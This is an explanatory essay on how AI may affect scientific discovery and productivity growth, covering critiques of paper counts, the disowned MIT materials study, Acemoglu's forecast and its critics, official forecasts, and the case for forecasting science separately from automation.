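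Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that overproduction is part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many papers, and when a field publishes far more than that, its members rely on work that is already well known. A new idea from an unknown author then has less chance of being noticed. Universities make this worse by rewarding the number of papers, which favours safe projects. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

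They add three ways in which AI could do harm even if overproduction is not to blame:

- Scientists who don't understand AI tools make mistakes with them. Researchers have found errors in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields.
- AI can make good predictions from a bad theory and so keep the theory alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to their orbits.
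- AI can solve problems without anyone learning much from the solution. In the 1970s the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that others left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained.

Thurston's experience looks more relevant after 2026, since mathematicians such as Bryna Kra have complained that AI's proofs bury their ideas.

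The argument is weakest where it infers a cause from the paradox. Diminishing returns to research would also produce steady progress from a 500-fold increase in papers. In that case, extra research still helps, though less than it used to, and doing less of it would slow science further. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new tools and new fields keep supplying easy problems, so diminishing returns can be only part of the explanation. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same pattern.

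### Replies and remedies

A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it discusses the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it criticises concern much more capable systems. The results of 2026 support that objection. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November did not depend on mathematicians writing more papers, and it easily attracted attention. Scarce attention does the most harm to ideas that nobody was waiting for, so it hinders theory change more than the solution of famous problems.

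AI could also relieve the shortage of reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the projects Black Spatula and YesNoError, which use AI to look for errors in published papers. They have also built tests for AI agents that try to reproduce results. For now, though, AI is adding to the work. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

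AI reviewers would help less if they tended to miss the same problems as the AI systems that helped write the papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a model of a field that combines many imperfect studies. In this model, using more AI produces more studies, but it also makes their errors more alike and causes more negative results to disappear. A mix of people and AI does better than full automation, and the best share of AI is lower in mature fields, which already have plenty of evidence.

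When studies share errors, even an enormous increase in research output can add little accuracy. If the errors in any two studies have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million such studies is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones.

The other main remedy is to fund unusual research deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, expect ideas to become so easy to produce that progress will be limited by the laboratory time and money available to test them. They propose markets in which people and AI agents would compete for those resources, with rules to prevent duplicated work and keep projects varied. Funders may currently be favoring less unusual research. Ding and colleagues cite a study of the US National Institutes of Health in which grant proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

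A funder could change this without a market by reserving part of its budget for important questions with little existing data, and by paying to collect that data. This would address the cause of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, though nobody has yet shown that it would produce more major discoveries.

### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists seemed to have direct evidence that AI speeds up discovery. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described how a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who developed new materials. According to The Decoder, the claimed results were 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations.

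The paper appeared to trace AI's effect from the laboratory to finished products, which is what forecasters most wanted to know. A witness cited it to Congress within weeks, and *Nature* covered it. Daron Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor had supported the work.

In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to the two professors with doubts. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that both companies deny running the experiment or sharing any data, and that the number of research teams fell from 421 in an early draft to 221 in a later one. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them.

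MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

The case shows how little direct evidence there was, since one unpublished paper by a second-year student became so important to the debate. It is not evidence that AI fails to speed up discovery, but forecasts that used the paper's figures need to be redone without them.

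### Better evidence

Counts of discoveries are more useful than counts of papers. Thin papers could not have inflated djbinder's count of solved mathematical problems, because mathematicians had already posed the problems. Other scientists can also check the extra protein structures from AlphaFold users, although selection may explain some of them.

Economists can sometimes separate cause from selection by looking at a sudden change that the scientists they study did not choose. Oettl presents early results on the 2018 release of BERT, the model that Hao and colleagues used to find AI papers. He found that subfields of the social sciences and humanities that already had more AI experts gained new ones faster after the release. His results so far cover only who takes up AI, but economists could use the same method to study discoveries.

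A randomised trial would be more convincing. A funder could give AI tools to laboratories chosen by lot, then ask experts to judge all the results without knowing which laboratories had used the tools. But major discoveries are rare. If one project in 100 leads to a major discovery and AI doubles that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the share of hypotheses that survive an independent experiment would be much easier. If AI raised that share from 20 to 30 percent, about 290 hypotheses in each group would be enough.

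## Whether to forecast scientific advances separately from automation

Good trials of AI in research would take years, and governments and companies need forecasts before then. A forecaster can include science in a single estimate of AI's effect on the economy, leave it out as Acemoglu did, or forecast it separately from automation and report both results. Separate forecasts are the best choice, but they are hard to make because the same AI systems do both office work and research.

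### The case for two forecasts

The argument has four premises about scientific advances and the automation of existing work:

1. They raise productivity through different mechanisms.
2. Forecasters have to judge them on different evidence.
3. They arrive on different schedules.
4. They carry different kinds of uncertainty.

Automation makes existing work cheaper, and the gain stops growing once every firm that can benefit has adopted it. A discovery adds knowledge that any number of firms can use and that researchers can build on. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and "inventions in the method of invention", which improve research itself, from innovations whose effect on productivity growth fades once the market is saturated.

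Tyler Cowen doubts that scientific advances can be clearly separated from automation. In a 2024 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, about Acemoglu's paper, he asked how "new science" differs from TFP in an economic model, and whether better software engineering counts as science. His doubt is reasonable, because cheaper invoicing and better batteries can both appear in the statistics simply as higher productivity. But forecasters can sort most cases by who benefits. If AI helps a bank write its own payment software faster, the gain counts as automation because only that bank saves money, whereas a faster algorithm that every bank can copy counts as science. Some classifications will be arbitrary, so forecasters should fix the rule in advance and count each gain only once.

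Forecasters should also count only what AI adds. Normal growth already includes a steady supply of discoveries, and output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years despite many new technologies. If AI finds a material that chemists would have found two years later anyway, its contribution is two extra years of using the material.

The premise about evidence is easier to defend. Trials with customer-service workers measure how much time AI saves on ordinary tasks, but they are almost no help in predicting whether it can find a new superconductor. AI's results in mathematics are equally unhelpful for predicting how fast small firms will automate their invoices. Progress in the two areas has already diverged. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, August 2026) quoted Acemoglu as praising "the way proofs are being done", although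 he still saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

Forecasting scientific advances separately from automation is difficult because both depend on how fast the same AI models improve. Anyone who underestimates that pace will probably get both forecasts too low. The two forecasts should therefore share an assumption about AI progress but use separate evidence for its effects.

The premise about schedules is the weakest. A firm can start using an AI assistant within months, while a new drug may take nine years to reach patients, but often automation is slow and science is fast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most common reason economists gave for expecting only modest growth from AI was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. A better algorithm for training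 AI, by contrast, can be in use within weeks. Forecasters should therefore estimate dates for each effect and not assume that science always comes later.

Forecasters can measure the share of tasks that AI affects and the savings on each, and improve the figures every year, but they can't do this for a discovery nobody has made. Estimates of automation also vary widely. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and almost all of that range comes from automation. The range for automation should narrow as firms report their AI use and savings, but ten more years of data may do much less to narrow the range for major discoveries.

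The difference in mechanism would justify separate forecasts even if the other three premises were false. A forecaster needs one equation for cost savings and another for new ideas, whatever numbers go into them.

### The dispute over Acemoglu's exclusion

Forecasting scientific advances separately from automation means giving them their own estimate, or at least a range and a probability. If a forecaster omits them instead, many readers will assume that their effect is zero.

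Near the end of his paper, Acemoglu lists four kinds of effect AI could have, the first being a rapid revolution in every part of the economy. He writes that this "cannot be completely ruled out", that there is no evidence of it so far, and that he does not address it. He cites a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, published before ChatGPT came out, for the lack of evidence. He gives the 0.66 percent limit in the abstract without mentioning science.

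Cowen called Acemoglu "the prisoner of his own assumptions" on this point. He argued that large gains from science in years 10 to 15 would make the paper misleading, even if its words were literally defensible. Suppose AI-designed materials began to transform manufacturing in 2036. Acemoglu's figure for 2034 could be exactly right, but a government that used it to plan pensions for 2040 would plan badly. Acemoglu states his horizon clearly, so the government would be partly at fault. A second forecast with a later date would prevent this mistake.

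Cowen also objected that Acemoglu left out new goods, and compared AI to international trade, which benefits people partly by bringing them things they could not buy before. Other critics have complained that Acemoglu dismissed what may be AI's largest effect in a single sentence. One sentence would be enough in a paper about cost savings, but the title *The simple macroeconomics of AI* implies a broader subject.

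On Conversations with Tyler in July 2026, Acemoglu divided his paper into a method, a set of numbers and an attempt to ground the industry's "crazy estimates", and said he would change only the numbers today. He said AI contributes through savings on existing work and by doing new things, but the paper's 0.66 percent estimate covers only the savings. He added that AI agents might soon make it much easier to build the applications that small firms need, which would be a "game-changer", though he still expected this to be fairly slow.

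He also said that his fellow economists mostly use AI to save labour, and that he saw none of them using it to generate ideas they could not have had otherwise. He thinks only the very best papers add much to collective knowledge, so nobody should care if AI helped him write three more of his below-average ones.

Acemoglu thinks very large gains from automation would require something like general AI. In June he told Lichtenberg that he doubted it was close, partly because models fail to make non-obvious connections between fields. Within four months, OpenAI's model made many such connections in mathematics. That reason now looks weak, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

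His condition also applies less to science than to automation. To replace an office worker, a system has to do nearly everything in the job every day, but it has to make a discovery only once and can be useless at everything else. AlphaFold, for example, can't do office work. Large gains from science could therefore come without general AI, although firms would still have to put the discoveries to use.

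### What an unlikely advance does to the average

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that AI raises TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, and a 5 percent chance that a scientific advance makes the gain 20 percent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones. The expected gain, which is the average over both outcomes, is

(0.95 × 0.66%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 0.63% + 1.00% = 1.63%

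The unlikely outcome supplies about three-fifths of the average. The table shows how the result changes with the chance and size of the advance.

| Chance of the advance | Average gain if the advance is worth 20% | Share of the average from the advance | Average gain if the advance is worth 50% | Share of the average from the advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 23% | 1.15% | 43% |
| 5% | 1.63% | 61% | 3.13% | 80% |
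| 10% | 2.59% | 77% | 5.59% | 89% |

The most probable gain is 0.66 percent in every row. If a scientific advance is worth 20 percent, science accounts for more than half of the average gain once the chance of that advance exceeds about 3.2 percent. Forecasters can't use better data on office work to determine whether that chance is 1 percent or 10 percent, so after a certain point, refining the 0.66 percent figure does little to improve their estimate of the average.

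Reporting only the 1.63 percent would also be a mistake, because in this example it is never the actual result. A budget office planning for the most likely case needs the 0.66 percent. An agency deciding how much to spend on testing AI-designed drugs needs to know about the 20 percent and how likely it is. A forecaster can serve both by reporting the two outcomes separately.

### What official forecasters do

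The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that Congress uses for its budgets. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people and firms adopt generative AI. The expected effect is small. By 2036, output would be 1 percent higher than without AI, according to Fortune (2026).

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, trace the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projection to an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy. CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect after the coming decade, when many of today's discoveries would start to matter. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include a bigger boost if he were writing a forecast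 now.

The table compares CBO's projection with Acemoglu's estimate and with two others that Karger and colleagues cite. One is from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the other is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Forecaster | What AI raises | Total effect over about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP | 0.9 to 1.2%, if investment rises only modestly |
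| CBO | Output | 1% by 2036 |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and GDP | 1.5% by 2035 |
| OECD | Output per worker or hour, in countries with high exposure to AI | About 4 to 14% |

The OECD gives its estimate as 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which compounds to the total in the table.

Penn Wharton's estimate of the gain from AI rises to only 3.7 percent by 2075, so the 40 years after 2035 add about 2 percent. Gains from adoption follow this pattern when most of them come early. If new discoveries from AI also raised annual growth by just 0.1 percentage points, they would add about 4 percent more over those 40 years.

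Each of these figures is for AI as a whole, so a reader can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from new science. If CBO doubled its estimate next year, the new total alone would not show whether the office expected more adoption or more discoveries.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Some economists describe several possible futures instead of choosing a single number. Dynan and colleagues use four scenarios. In three of them, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth beyond what CBO assumes, and in the fourth it adds a full point. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult". Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios either.

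In the scenarios, an extra half-point of annual TFP growth makes GDP about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Federal debt, which CBO expects to reach 175 percent of GDP after thirty years, would be lower by 39 percent of GDP. This assumes Congress does not spend the gains or return them in tax cuts, but Dynan and colleagues note that Congress has usually kept revenue and most spending roughly in line with GDP.

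When scenarios have no probabilities, their creators avoid overstating what they know, but governments can't use the scenarios to decide how much to spend on preparing for each one. Readers have to supply the probabilities themselves, and many will probably treat the middle scenario as the forecast.

The four scenarios differ mainly in who receives the extra income and how many people lose their jobs. The extra half-point could come from cheaper office work or from new medicines, and the two would affect the budget differently. Unlike cheaper office work, for example, a treatment that gave people five more years of retirement would raise pension spending.

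### A survey of economists and forecasters

Karger and colleagues attached probabilities to their scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
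- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers reduce years of research to months or even days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 12.6 percent and the public put it at 18.1 percent.

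Participants then forecast the economy overall, allowing for everything they thought might happen, and under each of the three scenarios. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth, overall and in the rapid scenario. "AI experts" are the participants from industry and policy.

| Group | GDP, 2025–29: overall | GDP, 2025–29: if rapid | GDP, 2045–49: overall | GDP, 2045–49: if rapid | TFP, late 2040s: overall | TFP, late 2040s: if rapid |
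|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

In the rapid scenario, where AI could do years of research in days, the economists' forecasts are surprisingly low. The median economist expects TFP to grow by only 2 percent a year in the late 2020s and 2.5 percent in the late 2040s. Besides slow adoption, the reasons economists gave included shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and ageing populations. They were also much less sure about this scenario. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, which gave a 10 percent chance of GDP growth above 8.4 percent a year.

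Even this cautious forecast gives the rapid scenario some weight in the average. For the late 2020s, the economists' overall forecast for TFP growth is 1.2 percent a year. Removing a 14 percent chance of 2 percent growth would lower it to about 1.07 percent. The difference of 0.13 points a year, if it lasted a decade, would be about twice Acemoglu's whole estimate. (This is rough, because medians don't combine exactly as averages do.)

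The survey by Karger and colleagues also suggests that economists' disagreement about the long run is more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. Tom Cunningham of METR had argued that they differ mainly over capability. The survey can't show whether they disagree about automation or about science, because participants forecast only the total effect. Two economists could both forecast 3.5 percent growth, one expecting cheaper services and the other expecting new energy technology.

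Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting for experience and location made little difference. The survey also closed before most of the mathematical results of 2026. By late 2026, AI had probably passed the slow scenario's 2030 level in software, so respondents to a new survey might give that scenario less weight.

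### The economists' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement published by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and warned that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They asked leaders to study the economics of this change and build institutions to steer it towards helping people. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, they did not call for AI development to slow.

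The statement is compatible with the survey, in which economists expected ordinary growth. An economist can forecast 2.5 percent growth and still think a 14 percent chance of rapid progress deserves urgent preparation. The signatories wrote "may" and gave no probability, so the statement is better evidence of how seriously they take an extreme outcome than of how likely they think it is.

Some of the organisers were open about how little they knew. Cunningham said economists were "driving in the fog". Anton Korinek warned that AI might leave only a few years to adapt, compared with decades for steam, electricity and computers. Korinek was on leave at the time and working for Anthropic, which has an interest in how important people think AI is.

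### Where the two forecasts overlap

Scientific advances and automation are hardest to forecast separately in AI research. When an AI agent writes code for an engineer at OpenAI, it automates a software task and saves some of the engineer's time. The same code may also help train a better model, which then automates more office work and searches for more drugs. A task-based estimate would count only the engineer's saved time. Attributing the whole effect to science would also be wrong, since much of it would appear as cheaper office work.

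The overlap also affects how forecasters can combine their results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that very fast AI progress has a 10 percent chance of happening. If it happens, automation raises output by 10 percent and science by 20 percent. Otherwise, neither has much effect. Forecasters can add the average gain from automation to the average gain from science to get the correct average total gain, as long as neither changes the other.

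But the chance of both large gains is 10 percent, because they have the same cause. Someone who treated the two forecasts as independent would multiply 10 percent by 10 percent and get 1 percent. They would get the average gain right but underestimate the chance of an extreme outcome by a factor of ten. If better AI research also feeds back into both, their average will be wrong too.

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by first estimating how likely AI is to reach each of several levels of capability, as Karger and colleagues did, and then forecasting automation and science separately at each level. The forecaster should use the same rule at every level to decide which gains count as automation and which as science. Korinek and colleagues already calculate the two separately in each of their scenarios, but they leave out probabilities and the feedback from research to better AI.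 The automation of AI research belongs in the first step because its main product is better AI.
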